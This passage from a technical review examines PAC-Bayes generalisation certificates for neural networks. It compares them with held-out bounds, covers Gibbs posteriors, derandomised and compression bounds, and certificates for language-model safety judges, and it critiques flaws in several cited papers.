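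A union bound extends the held-out bound to several candidates and loosens it only slightly. If the convolutional MNIST network were the best of the 210 settings in the 2021 grid, with an error of 1.18% on the withheld images, its held-out bound would rise from 1.35% to 1.46%. The bound would reach the published certificate of 1.55% only with tens of thousands of candidates.

PAC-Bayes needs the same correction for any choice that changes the prior, so only the posterior can be chosen without one. This helps little when the best certificates come from posteriors that have barely moved from the prior, even though gradient descent searches a continuum that no finite list of candidates covers.

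### When data are scarce

Setting aside half of 60,000 images reduces accuracy only slightly, but setting aside half of 60 may make the network much less accurate. The case for PAC-Bayes should therefore be strongest on small datasets, but the confidence term also loosens the bound most there. If a network makes one error on 18 withheld examples and δ = 0.1, the binomial tail bound is 19.9%, the Chernoff bound is 24.4%, and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound for a posterior equal to the prior is 34.7%. The posterior has to learn enough from the withheld examples to make up the difference.

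*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, by Foong and co-authors, tested whether a PAC-Bayes certificate can beat a bound from held-out data. They used synthetic problems with a single input and two classes, and data sets of 30 to 60 points. They trained a separate learning algorithm for each bound so that the outcome wouldn't depend on one that happened to suit a particular kind of bound. Each algorithm was a neural network that takes a data set and returns a classifier or a posterior, trained on 80,000 such problems to minimize its own bound on average. For the PAC-Bayes bounds, they also trained the prior. They tried using 0% to 80% of the data for the prior (or, for the test-set bounds, for training) and compared the best results on 1,024 new problems.

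PAC-Bayes did slightly better than the Chernoff bound. The binomial tail bound gave the lowest values overall, with 40% of the data used for training and 60% held out. Foong and co-authors also recall that in 2005 John Langford found test-set bounds to be tighter on data sets of about 145 examples.

However, at the 40% split, the classifier with the lowest risk bound had roughly double the true risk of the PAC-Bayes posterior, which had learnt from all the points. This is stronger support for PAC-Bayes than any of the certificate comparisons. In practice, one might test a network on held-out data and then retrain it on all the data, but the held-out bound doesn't cover the retrained network. A PAC-Bayes posterior can use all the data and still have its own certificate.

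Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, reached a more favourable conclusion on real data. They took four classification data sets with 3,751 to 11,183 examples and randomly deleted up to 98% of each. They then trained small fully connected networks on the remaining data in two ways. For the PAC-Bayes networks, they used all the remaining data, with 50% to 80% of it for the prior. For the ordinary networks, they trained on 90% and held out 10% for a Chernoff or binomial tail bound. All the bounds held with 96.5% confidence, and they repeated each run five times.

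PAC-Bayes certificates and test-set bounds were comparable when most of the data was kept, but the certificates were clearly tighter once at least 75% was removed. The gap was widest on the two smallest data sets, Spambase and Bioresponse, where the test-set bounds reached 70% to 80% while the certificates stayed below 20% and 50%, respectively. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues conclude that self-certified learning has been achieved for small data sets.

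Fixing the test set at 10% of the data makes this a weak comparison. With 98% of Spambase removed, 92 examples remain, and about nine of them are in the test set. Even with no errors on nine examples, the binomial tail bound is 31%, and with three errors it is 68%. Someone who wanted a tight bound would hold out more. If they trained on half of the 92 examples and the network made five errors on the other 46, the bound would be 23%. The PAC-Bayes experiments, meanwhile, reserved between 20% and 50% of their data for the certificate and used whichever split gave the lowest one. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues mention that holding out 20% gave similar results, but on Spambase that is only 18 examples.

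The Spambase certificate is also surprisingly low. At most 46 of the 92 examples could be used to compute it, so the confidence term contributes at least 0.137 to K. A certificate below 20% then requires an empirical error below 3%, even with a KL of zero. Similar networks trained on thousands of Spambase messages had test errors of about 6%. The posterior may have fitted the 46 examples almost perfectly with a KL of less than 4 nats. Alternatively, the confidence term may have used all 92 examples, just as the larger 2021 certificates seem to have used the full training set. An empirical error of 6.5% would then have been low enough. Choosing the best split should also have added a union-bound term, which is negligible for MNIST but not for 46 examples.

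Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that their findings differ from those of Foong and co-authors because the two studies used different data and training methods. The choice of data split seems a simpler explanation. Foong and co-authors used the best split for each method, and the best split for the binomial tail bound held out six times the share of data allowed in the Spambase comparison. An experiment on real data that tuned both splits and corrected for the tuning with a union bound would settle much of the question.

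### Certifying and explaining

Dziugaite and colleagues concede that anyone with extra data who only wants the tightest bound on a classifier's risk should use most of the data to train a better classifier and hold out a small fraction to measure its risk. They defend PAC-Bayes because a held-out bound is "useless for understanding", since it shows that a network generalises but not why. The KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound depends on the learning algorithm and the data, so a small value can be part of an explanation.

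This defence works better for some priors than for others. If a posterior has moved 5 nats from a prior trained on 35,000 images, the small KL explains why the posterior performs about as well as the prior. It doesn't explain why the prior network generalises, although nearly all the learning happened in training that network. The evidence that it generalises comes from the withheld examples, as it would in a held-out bound. A bound would need a prior that doesn't depend on the data to explain all of the learning, and such bounds are much looser.

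## Why the bounds stay loose without a learnt prior

With a data-free prior, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certified an error of at most 31.6% for a fully connected MNIST network whose test error was 9.2%. Almost none of that gap comes from the inequality, since replacing binary kl could reduce K by at most about 0.0001. The other possible sources are the Gaussian posterior, the use of weights instead of functions to measure complexity, and the prior. On MNIST, the first two together seem to add about 5 percentage points to the gap, and the prior accounts for most of the rest.

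### What independent Gaussian weights cost

Nearly all the posteriors so far give each weight its own independent Gaussian noise, which is called the mean-field approximation. Suppose a network depends on the sum of two weights but not on their difference, and still works well when noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.01. The prior's standard deviation is 0.1 for each weight. With independent noise, each weight needs a standard deviation of about 0.007, which adds 4.3 nats to the KL divergence. A posterior with correlated weights adds only half as much, because it can keep the noise in the sum small while the difference varies as widely as under the prior.

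In *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023) measured how much restricting the posterior's shape loosens the bound by estimating the bound for the best posterior of any shape. For the lambda bound with λ = 1, that posterior is the Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to the prior times exp(−n × loss). They drew weights from it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape that is low where the density is high. Each step gives the ball a random push, follows its path using gradients, and accepts or rejects the end point. In the long run, the ball visits each region in proportion to its probability.

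The KL is harder to get, because the Gibbs density contains a normalising constant that nobody can compute directly. Thermodynamic integration, a method from physics, avoids the problem. Let L(β) be the average loss under the distribution proportional to the prior times exp(−βn × loss), so that β = 0 gives the prior and β = 1 the Gibbs posterior. Then

KL = n × [∫ L(β) dβ − L(1)], with the integral taken from 0 to 1.

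Ujváry and colleagues ran four chains of 5,000 samples at each of several β values. They used small fully connected networks and data-free priors, and compared the results with those from Gaussian posteriors trained on the same objective. The two-class task was to tell odd digits from even ones.

| Data | Posterior | Training error | Test error | KL/n | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class MNIST | Gaussian | 9.60% | 9.28% | 0.0105 | 16.40% |
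| Two-class MNIST | Gibbs | 4.04% | 4.15% | 0.0195 | 10.80% |
| MNIST at 14 × 14 pixels | Gaussian | 13.89% | 13.13% | 0.0140 | 23.79% |
| MNIST at 14 × 14 pixels | Gibbs | 6.95% | 7.23% | 0.0381 | 18.55% |
| MNIST | Gaussian | 12.36% | 12.00% | 0.0196 | 20.70% |
| MNIST | Gibbs | 6.53% | 6.91% | 0.0334 | 17.59% |

The Gibbs posteriors moved further from the prior but made about half as many errors, and their certificates were 3 to 6 points lower. With half of the ten-class training data, the gap was only half a point.

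These certificates include a large allowance for sampling error, because thinning the chains left only 1,000 to 3,000 samples. Inverting the reported errors and KLs without that allowance gives certificates of 19.9% and 14.9% on ten-class MNIST, and 14.5% and 9.2% on the two-class task. The gap is then about 5 points on both tasks.

The Gibbs figures are estimates rather than guarantees because they assume that the chains converged, which diagnostics can support but never prove. The sampling allowance also requires independent samples, and thinning at best makes them uncorrelated. With a different allowance, based on a large-sample approximation, the ten-class certificate is 12.7%. That requires a KL/n of about 0.02 instead of 0.033, so the KL estimate depends heavily on how one treats sampling error.

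Ujváry and colleagues therefore add a more cautious version, which replaces the estimated KL with the Gaussian posterior's KL plus n times its loss. This sum is a valid upper bound on the KL unless the chains sampled from a distribution much further from the Gibbs posterior than the Gaussian is. The resulting certificates are 18.8% on ten-class MNIST and 11.8% on the two-class task, still below the Gaussian posterior's certificates.

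A certificate needs an overestimate of the integral. The researchers use the trapezium rule, which gives one if L(β) is convex, but their proof of convexity contains a sign error, and the claim is false in general. For example, a prior might give 90% of its probability to a network with a total loss of 10 and the rest to a network with no loss. As β goes from 0 to 0.1 and then 0.2, the average loss falls from 9 to 7.7 and then 5.5. The second drop is larger than the first, so L(β) is not convex there. The error is probably small when the values of β are closely spaced. Using the value of L(β) at the left end of each interval would guarantee an overestimate, because L(β) never increases.

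The objective may also account for some of the 5-point gap. Both posteriors were trained with λ = 1 on bounded cross-entropy, which penalises the KL more than a certificate on the error rate warrants. A Gaussian posterior with a better-tuned penalty might narrow the gap.

*Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation* (Pitas, 2019) tested which components of Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 bounds mattered. The experiments used networks with two hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the ten classes either kept or merged into five or two. The posterior's mean stayed at the trained weights throughout. On MNIST, moving the prior's centre from zero to the random initial weights turned vacuous bounds into informative ones. Fitting a separate variance for every weight by gradient descent then barely improved the bounds over those from a single shared variance.

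Part of the reason was poor optimisation. Near the trained weights the loss is roughly quadratic, and for a weight with curvature h the best posterior variance s² satisfies

1/s² = 1/σ² + h/β,

where σ² is the prior's variance and β is now the weight on the KL in the objective. Weights that the loss barely depends on keep the prior's variance, and the others get less noise. Using this formula instead of gradient descent improved the MNIST bounds by 5 to 10%. Pitas also chose the prior's variances from the training data, which the theorem forbids, to see how much a better prior variance could help. That gave another 5 to 10%, and the bounds were still far from tight. On CIFAR-10 they were all vacuous.

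Allowing correlations between the weights that feed the same unit helped more. At low to medium training errors, it improved the MNIST bounds by 8.2% for ten classes, 7.5% for five and 4.4% for two, even relative to the independent posteriors with the forbidden prior. These gains are similar to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, although the two studies used different networks and bounds.

### Different weights, same function

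A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The smallest two-layer ReLU network computes

f(x) = w₂ · max(w₁x, 0).

Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves f(x) the same for every x, but it changes the KL. Suppose each weight has a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The KL is then 4.6 nats. After rescaling, the posterior for w₁ has mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and the posterior for w₂ has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.01. The KL rises to 54.1 nats, although the distribution of predictions is unchanged.

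Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, use this freedom to shrink the KL. A rescaled posterior is still a posterior and makes the same errors as before, so the ordinary bound covers it and one can choose the factors after training. For a Gaussian prior centred on zero, they prove that exactly one set of factors is best and that adjusting one hidden unit at a time converges to it. In the one-unit example, the best factor makes the average squares of w₁ and w₂ equal, which brings the KL from 54.1 nats back to 4.6.

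They also prove that one could in principle get a tighter bound. The rescaling factors could be random and depend on the weights. Better still, the KL could compare quantities that rescaling does not affect, namely the signs of the weights and the product of the weights along each path from input to output. These quantities determine the function, so a bound based on them is valid. This KL is never larger than any of the others because, by the data processing inequality, applying the same map to draws from two distributions can't increase the KL between them. But nobody can compute it for a realistic network, because a product of Gaussian weights has no convenient distribution and paths that share a weight are not independent.

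With fixed factors, the KL typically fell to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half, and some vacuous bounds became informative. The experiments covered fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters and a CIFAR-10 network with about 5.2 million.

The certificates in the earlier sections would probably not shrink nearly as much. Rouchouse and colleagues took networks from ordinary training, added noise of one fixed width to all the weights, and centred the prior on zero. None of these steps was designed to keep the KL low. If training instead finds the independent Gaussian posterior with the lowest bound, rescaling can't improve it. The rescaled posterior would also consist of independent Gaussians and make the same errors, so if its KL were lower, its bound would be lower too, and the original would not have been the best. Their result on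 the best rescaling factors also does not cover priors centred on the initial weights, a choice that Pitas found to matter a great deal.

The Gibbs posterior has no such slack. Its density relative to the prior depends on the weights only through the loss, so this ratio is the same for all weight vectors that compute the same function. The KL between posterior and prior is therefore the same over weights as over functions. The 5-point gap between the Gaussian and Gibbs certificates thus includes both the effect of restricting the posterior to Gaussians and the effect of measuring the KL over weights instead of functions.

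### What is left for the prior

Even without the sampling allowance, the Gibbs certificate on ten-class MNIST is 14.9%, more than twice the test error of 6.9%. Choosing another posterior can't remove much of that difference, because the Gibbs posterior is already the best one for its objective. Its KL divergence from the prior is about 2,000 nats, which measures how far the posterior has to move from random weights to produce networks that recognise digits.

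Only a better prior reduces the KL term. In the 2021 experiments, a learnt prior lowered the certificate from 31.6% to 2.8%, several times the 5-point reduction that a better posterior seems to offer. A better data-free prior can't remove the KL term entirely, since even the oracle prior of Dziugaite and colleagues leaves some KL.

### Whether the KL grows with the number of parameters

García-Pérez and colleagues attribute the loose bounds to the size of the networks. They write that the KL penalty "scales with the extrinsic dimensionality of the parametric space", meaning the total number of weights, although a network's intrinsic dimensionality is much lower. They think PAC-Bayes in its current state is very unlikely to explain why deep learning is so effective.

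The KL can be proportional to the number of weights. The preprint *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) includes an example as a baseline, in which every weight has a standard deviation of 1 under the prior and 0.048 under the posterior. The narrowing alone adds 2.5 nats per weight to the KL, or about 10.7 million nats for a network with 4.2 million parameters. The square-root bound on that network's error rate is 947%.

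That result comes from a badly matched prior. A weight that keeps the prior's mean and standard deviation adds nothing to the KL, however many such weights there are. If the prior had also used a standard deviation of 0.048, only the shifts in the means would have contributed to the KL.

When researchers train the posterior to minimise a bound, the KL grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of García-Pérez and colleagues, the larger of two four-layer networks had 32 times as many parameters as the smaller one, but with the exact objective its KL/n was only 1.5 times as large (0.077 compared with 0.051). In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments with two-hidden-layer networks, the KL was also 1.5 times as large for seven times as many parameters.

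Noise is one reason for some growth. If a unit adds up 600 inputs of size 1, and each weight has a standard deviation of 0.03, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.73. With 2,400 inputs it is 1.47. Halving every weight's standard deviation would restore the original noise level, but it would add 0.32 nats per weight to the KL term, or about 760 nats for that one unit. A narrower prior would avoid this increase, but every shift in a weight would then add more to the KL term.

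The KL can also be small because the network has learnt nothing, as happened in the even larger networks of García-Pérez and colleagues, where the posteriors stayed at the prior.

With learnt priors, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues saw the opposite trend. The KL was lower in their 13- and 15-layer CIFAR-10 networks than in their 9-layer one.

The two findings are compatible because the KL from a data-free prior reflects everything the network learns, while the KL from a learnt prior reflects only the corrections made after the prior's training. The deeper networks had more accurate priors, which probably left less to correct. Three architectures, with one selected run each, are not enough to show that the KL generally falls with size.

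In principle, the KL need not depend on the number of weights. If the posterior is the prior restricted to weight vectors with low error, its KL is −log of the prior probability of drawing such a vector, and adding weights that don't affect the network's output leaves that probability unchanged. The pessimism of García-Pérez and colleagues is therefore justified for independent Gaussian weights around a random centre, but it doesn't extend to every PAC-Bayes bound. Compression bounds, for example, depend on the length of a network's description instead. Ujváry and colleagues tested only small networks, so how the KL of the Gibbs posterior behaves in large ones remains an open question.

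### A claim to have removed the dependence on size

Vashishtha claims certificates of about 9% for most of six MNIST networks, with no learnt prior and no dependence on the number of parameters, but the proof fails at one step.

The preprint puts the prior on data distributions instead of on weights, using a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over probability distributions. The training examples turn this prior into a posterior, and a fixed training algorithm maps each data distribution drawn from the prior or the posterior to a network. The preprint correctly concludes from the data processing inequality that the KL between the two resulting distributions over networks is at most the KL between the two Dirichlet processes.

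The main theorem then uses a different quantity. It divides the data space into cells and computes the KL only between the distributions of the cells' probabilities. The preprint itself describes the full divergence as the supremum over all such partitions, so the value for any one partition is a lower limit on it. The KL between networks and the partition's KL are thus both below the full divergence, and nothing in the proof makes the first smaller than the second. The certificate needs exactly that. (The path products of Rouchouse and colleagues are safe because they determine the network's function, whereas cell probabilities do not determine which network comes out of training.)

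Using the full divergence would not fix the theorem, since that divergence is infinite for a continuous base distribution, such as the uniform one in the experiments. This is because every draw from the posterior puts some weight on the exact training examples, while a draw from the prior almost surely puts none there.

The theorem also has impossible consequences. It allows any partition, including a single-cell partition, whose KL is zero. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the theorem would then guarantee an error rate of at most 0.015% for any network with no training errors, even one that had memorised random labels.

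The published certificates have the same flaw. For all six networks, the certificate equals the training error plus 8.70 percentage points. The 256 cells divide the images without regard to their labels, so the same amount would be added if the labels were random. A network that had memorised random labels for the ten digits would receive a certificate of 8.7% and have a true error rate of 90%.

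## Certifying fixed networks and large models

Most people deploy one fixed set of weights, which the certificate of a stochastic network does not cover.

A bound on the average risk carries over loosely to some fixed predictors. If the average is at most 2.8%, as for the fully connected MNIST network with a learnt prior, then by Markov's inequality at most a tenth of the posterior's networks can have a risk of 28% or more. A majority vote over the whole posterior errs only where at least half of the networks err, so its risk is at most twice the average, or 5.6% here. With the data-free prior, the average bound is 31.6%, so the majority-vote bound is 63%. Neither argument bounds the risk of the network at the posterior's mean.

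### One draw from the posterior

*A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021) bounds the risk of a single network whose weights are drawn once from the posterior and then kept fixed. The failure probability δ then covers both the draw of the data and the draw of the weights.

The simplest bound of this kind, which they credit to a 2020 paper by Rivasplata and co-authors, replaces the KL with the log-ratio of the posterior and prior densities at the drawn weights w:

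kl(p(w)‖R(w)) ≤ (log(Q(w)/P(w)) + log(2√n/δ))/n.

The proof is shorter than the one for the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. When exp(n·kl(p(w)‖R(w))) is multiplied by P(w)/Q(w), the product's average under Q equals the exponential's average under P, whose expected value over data sets is at most 2√n. Applying Markov's inequality once, to the data and the draw from Q jointly, then gives the bound.

The log-ratio averages to the KL, so K is on average no larger than for the stochastic network, though it varies from draw to draw. If the posterior has the same variances as the prior and differs only in its means, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of √(2·KL), which is 129 nats for a KL of 8,300. With 60,000 examples, a change of 129 nats shifts a certificate of about 31.6% by only 0.2 percentage points.

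The variation is more of a nuisance in training, where every step uses a new draw. Viallard and colleagues therefore replace the log-ratio with a Rényi divergence, the logarithm of the average of (Q/P)² under the prior, which doesn't depend on the draw. Deriving their bound takes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two applications of Markov's inequality, one for the weights and one for the data. For Gaussians with equal variances this divergence is exactly twice the KL, so

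kl(p(w)‖R(w)) ≤ (2·KL + log(16√n/δ³))/n.

The doubling raises the bound only slightly when the KL is small. An empirical error of 2.04%, a KL of 30 nats, 30,000 examples and δ = 0.025 are close to the values for the fully connected MNIST network with a learnt prior. With these values, the bound rises from 2.85% for the stochastic network to 3.24% for a single draw with the same empirical error. With the data-free prior's KL of 8,300 nats, it would rise from 31.6% to about 43%.

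Viallard and colleagues expect their Rényi bound to be looser than the log-ratio bound, but they prefer it because training on it is more stable. A researcher can train on the Rényi bound and then certify with the log-ratio bound, because the log-ratio bound holds for any posterior that a fixed procedure computes from the data.

Computing the empirical error of a single draw also takes only one pass over the data, without sampling 150,000 networks or allowing for sampling error. But the bound covers only that draw. Someone who draws ten networks and keeps the best has to compute each network's bound with δ/10 in place of δ.

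Their training method also lets them use the bound's own examples to decide when to stop training the prior. They save the network after each of T epochs, treat each saved version as a separate prior, and use those examples to choose one. A union bound makes this valid and adds log T, or 4.6 nats for 100 epochs.

### The network at the posterior's mean

A neural network's loss is not a convex function of its weights. If it were, the loss of the network at the posterior mean could never exceed the posterior's average loss, and the ordinary certificate would cover that network. Certifying it therefore requires other arguments.

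An older approach uses margins. The margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Suppose the posterior's noise never moves any score by more than γ/4, so that margins move by at most γ/2. Then wherever the mean network errs, every drawn network has a margin of at most γ/2, and wherever a drawn network has a margin that small, the mean network's margin is at most γ. The mean network's risk is therefore at most the fraction of training examples on which its margin is γ or less, plus a PAC-Bayes term. This bound counts correct predictions with margins of γ or less as errors. It also requires the noise to stay within the γ/4 limit on every possible input, which takes a narrow posterior, and narrow posteriors tend to have a large KL divergence.

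Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, start from an identity instead. Call the mean network's loss minus the posterior's average loss the Jensen gap. It has one value on the training data and another on the distribution behind them, and

risk of mean network ≤ its empirical risk + (gap on the distribution − gap on the training data) + PAC-Bayes term.

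Suppose the stochastic network has an average training loss of 0.10 and a certificate of 0.15, and the mean network has a training loss of 0.06. The mean network's loss is then 0.04 lower on the training data. If it is also 0.04 lower on new data, the mean network's risk is at most 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11. The bound therefore needs an allowance only for how much this gap might differ on new data, not for the gap itself.

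Lemire Paquin and colleagues limit that difference for all mean weights within a distance R of zero at once. For a posterior with standard deviation σ on every weight, the main penalty is

2c·(Rσ/√n)·√(β²J + ℓ²H),

where c can be taken as √π. The constants ℓ and β limit how steeply the loss changes with the network's scores and how quickly that slope changes. J and H measure how sensitive the scores are to the weights, through first and second derivatives, so flat regions of weight space have smaller penalties. A further penalty is proportional to σ²/√n. Both vanish as the data set grows, which is not true of every margin bound.

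Reducing σ lowers these penalties but raises the KL. If the prior and posterior use the same σ, halving it halves the main penalty and quadruples the KL.

The method requires a smooth loss, so it cannot be applied directly to the 0-1 loss. Lemire Paquin and colleagues instead apply it to a smooth loss, built from sigmoid functions, that is never below the 0-1 loss. For linear classifiers on MNIST, the version of their bound that uses kl inversion was tighter than a standard bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of predictors can fit random labels.

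Certificates for deep networks are further off because J and H involve the worst case over all weights within the radius, which is hard to compute. For networks with one hidden layer, Lemire Paquin and colleagues substitute the largest value they saw during training, so their results are estimates, not guarantees. On CIFAR-10, they test a training penalty that is inspired by the bound but also omits the worst case. By contrast, a single draw already has a computable certificate for any architecture.

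### A certified stand-in

One can also leave the deployed network alone and certify a different one that behaves like it. If a target network f errs on an example, then either a surrogate h also errs there or the two disagree. Hence

risk of f ≤ risk of h + probability that f and h disagree.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use this inequality to certify networks of any architecture. To bound the disagreement, they run both networks on m fresh unlabelled examples, count the cases where the predictions differ, and apply the binomial tail bound to the count. The target network can train on all the labelled data because the bound does not depend on its complexity.

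The risk of the surrogate needs a bound of its own, and they tried several kinds of surrogate:

- **A network trained on a random subset of the data.** The remaining labelled examples are a test set for it, so it has an ordinary held-out bound.
- **A network that a few chosen examples determine.** Pick-To-Learn is an algorithm that selects such examples. The bound charges for the choice: saying which 100 of 43,200 images determine the network takes about 700 nats.
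- **A compressed network**, with a complexity term based on its length in bits.
- **A stochastic network** trained with the code of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues.

The targets were a convolutional network on MNIST with a test error of 0.50% and a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.84%. The table gives the average limit on each target's error over five runs, at 99% confidence.

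| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compressed network | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Stochastic network | 4.83% | 28.13% |

Two earlier kinds of bound for unmodified networks were far looser. One based on dividing the input space into cells gave 86.6% and 90.6%, and one based on weight norms gave more than 300 million percent on MNIST.

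The inequality counts an example twice when the surrogate errs and the target is right, once in the surrogate's risk and once in the disagreement. The disagreement is at least the difference between the two risks, so the bound on the target's risk can't fall below the surrogate's risk plus this difference. The compressed CIFAR-10 surrogate had a test error of 14.95%, so the bound can't fall below about 24%, however much data one has. The method gives a tight bound only if the surrogate is nearly as accurate as the target.

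As with the learnt priors of 2021, most of the certified surrogates had done nearly all their learning before the PAC-Bayes or compression bound applied. The stochastic CIFAR-10 network started from weights trained on 60% or 70% of the training set, and its KL was 1.6 nats. The best compressed CIFAR-10 network hardly improved on its pretrained starting point, if at all. The random subset, which gave the lowest limits, relies directly on held-out data.

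In these experiments the unlabelled images came from labelled collections, about 10,800 of them for MNIST and 9,000 for CIFAR-10. With the labels, one could count the target's errors directly. At the targets' test error rates, the Chernoff bound would be about 0.7% on MNIST and 6.6% on CIFAR-10. Roughly 80 labelled CIFAR-10 images would be enough to match the 17.36% bound, and about 700 labelled MNIST images would match the 1.79% bound. Bazinet and colleagues rightly point out that unlabelled data are cheaper, but the method is useful only when one cannot get even a few hundred fresh labels.

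A more convincing use is comparing two versions of the same network. Many people deploy a quantised copy, which stores each weight in a few bits to save memory. The disagreement bound limits how much the copy's risk can exceed the original's, even when neither has a useful certificate. Bazinet and colleagues applied it to two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, trained to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. With 4-bit weights, the limit on the increase in error was about 2 percentage points.

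### From nats to bits

Compression gives a certificate for the fixed network itself. The prior is a distribution over descriptions: someone fixes a way of writing networks as strings of bits before seeing the data, and gives a network with a description of L bits a probability of at least 2<sup>−L</sup>. This is possible if no description is the beginning of another, because the numbers 2<sup>−L</sup> then add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). The posterior puts all its probability on one network, so

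KL ≤ L × log 2.

Each bit in a network's description adds 0.69 nats to the bound's complexity term. There are no random weights to sample. The bound holds for every describable network at once, so one may choose the network after seeing the data.

The description of an ordinary network is much too long. The 600-unit MNIST network of Dziugaite and Roy had 471,000 parameters, which take about 15 million bits at 32 bits each, or 10 million nats for some 55,000 examples. Bringing K down to 0.1 with 60,000 examples requires a description of at most about 8,700 bits, roughly one kilobyte.

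*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* measured a network's complexity by its compressed length, which shrinks when fewer parameters are trained or they are stored less precisely. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues went further by training the network inside a random low-dimensional subspace, so that a short vector and a fixed random matrix determine all the weights, and then quantising that vector. They obtained the 58.2% bound on CIFAR-10 this way, with a data-free prior.

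Lotfi and co-authors introduced SubLoRA for language models in 2024. It builds on LoRA, a common way of adapting a large model. LoRA freezes the original weight matrices and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to each. SubLoRA also confines those thin matrices to a random subspace. A follow-up paper used individual tokens (the word fragments that a model takes as input and produces as output) as data points, and it also used other compact forms of weight matrix.

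These bounds limit how badly a model predicts the next token in new text from the same distribution as its training text, but not how often its answers are false or harmful. The loss is cross-entropy, which is unbounded, so Lotfi and co-authors mix a small share of the uniform distribution into the model's probabilities. With a share of 0.001 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the largest possible loss is 17.7 nats. A model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of 10.8 nats, so a bound between these two values is formally non-vacuous but guarantees nothing better than guessing.

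### Certificates for safety judges

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify a narrower ability, that of a language model to judge whether a prompt and another model's response are safe or unsafe. The judge's risk is the probability of a wrong label on a new pair from the same source. They adapted five existing judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families, to the labels of four safety benchmarks.

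The original model adds no bits to the description, because it counts as part of the procedure that turns a description into a network. Only the adaptation has to be described, and Lamb and colleagues made that description very short. They started with an existing method that trains as few as one number per layer, each multiplying fixed random matrices, and rounded these numbers to 2 or 4 bits. With 2 bits, each number becomes −1, 0 or 1 times a scale.

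For the larger Llama Guard, which has 32 layers, the 32 values take 64 bits, and a separate 16-bit scale for each layer would take another 512. Lamb and colleagues' variant, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for the whole network, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80. The values and the scale, plus a random seed and a few bits for the settings, describe everything the 8-billion-parameter model learnt from the data.

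The code must also include its own length, which adds 11 bits here and brings the KL to 63 nats. K is then 0.088 with the 792 examples of Egida, a collection of attempts to get harmful answers out of models, and 0.0002 with the 300,567 examples of BeaverTails, a collection of labelled question-and-answer pairs.

The table gives the range over the five judges with LoRA-GT, at 95% confidence. The last column shows the test error with ordinary LoRA, whose certificate was 100% in every case.

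| Benchmark | Examples | Certificate | Test error | Test error, ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

On BeaverTails the certificates are within about 2 points of the test error, far closer than any data-free MNIST certificate. Lamb and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy compared with ordinary LoRA as generally slight. That is fair for some judges on the larger benchmarks, but on Egida the error nearly doubled for three of the five judges, from about 9–11% to 17–20%. (The Egida test set has only 196 examples, so each of these errors is uncertain by a few points.)

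They also conclude that the length of the adaptation affects the certificate more than the size of the judge does. This is partly by construction, because the original model adds nothing to the bound's complexity term, whatever its size.

#### How far to compress

Using fewer bits per number lowers K but can raise the error. Near an empirical error of 15%, one percentage point of error on Egida changes the certificate as much as 12 to 15 bits of description. On BeaverTails it changes the certificate as much as roughly 300 bits, because the dataset has many more examples and each bit therefore adds less to the bound. With one number per layer on the larger Llama Guard, going from 4 to 2 bits per number saves 64 bits. This tightens the certificate on Egida if the error rises by less than four or five points, but on BeaverTails only if it rises by less than about 0.2 points. Lamb and colleagues'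 averages are consistent with this, since 2 bits gave the best certificates on the two small benchmarks and 4 bits on the two large ones.

#### Which inequality was tightest

Lamb and colleagues compared several bounds on the same judges. A generalised form of Catoni's bound, which holds for all values of its parameter at once, was the tightest. On average, the square-root bound was looser by about 0.015, and the quadratic and lambda bounds by about 0.069.

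At the best parameter value, this bound is the kl inversion with a slightly smaller confidence term, so the comparison measures how much each relaxation loosens the bound. The quadratic and lambda bounds give the same value, as they must at the best λ.

They attribute the quadratic bound's poor results to a penalty that grows like √(KL/n), but the square-root bound has such a penalty too. The crossover at 1/4 explains the results better, since many of these certificates are above it. With an empirical error of 15% and K = 0.088, kl inversion gives 33.5%, the square-root bound 36.0% and the quadratic bound 42.3%.

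#### Held-out data again

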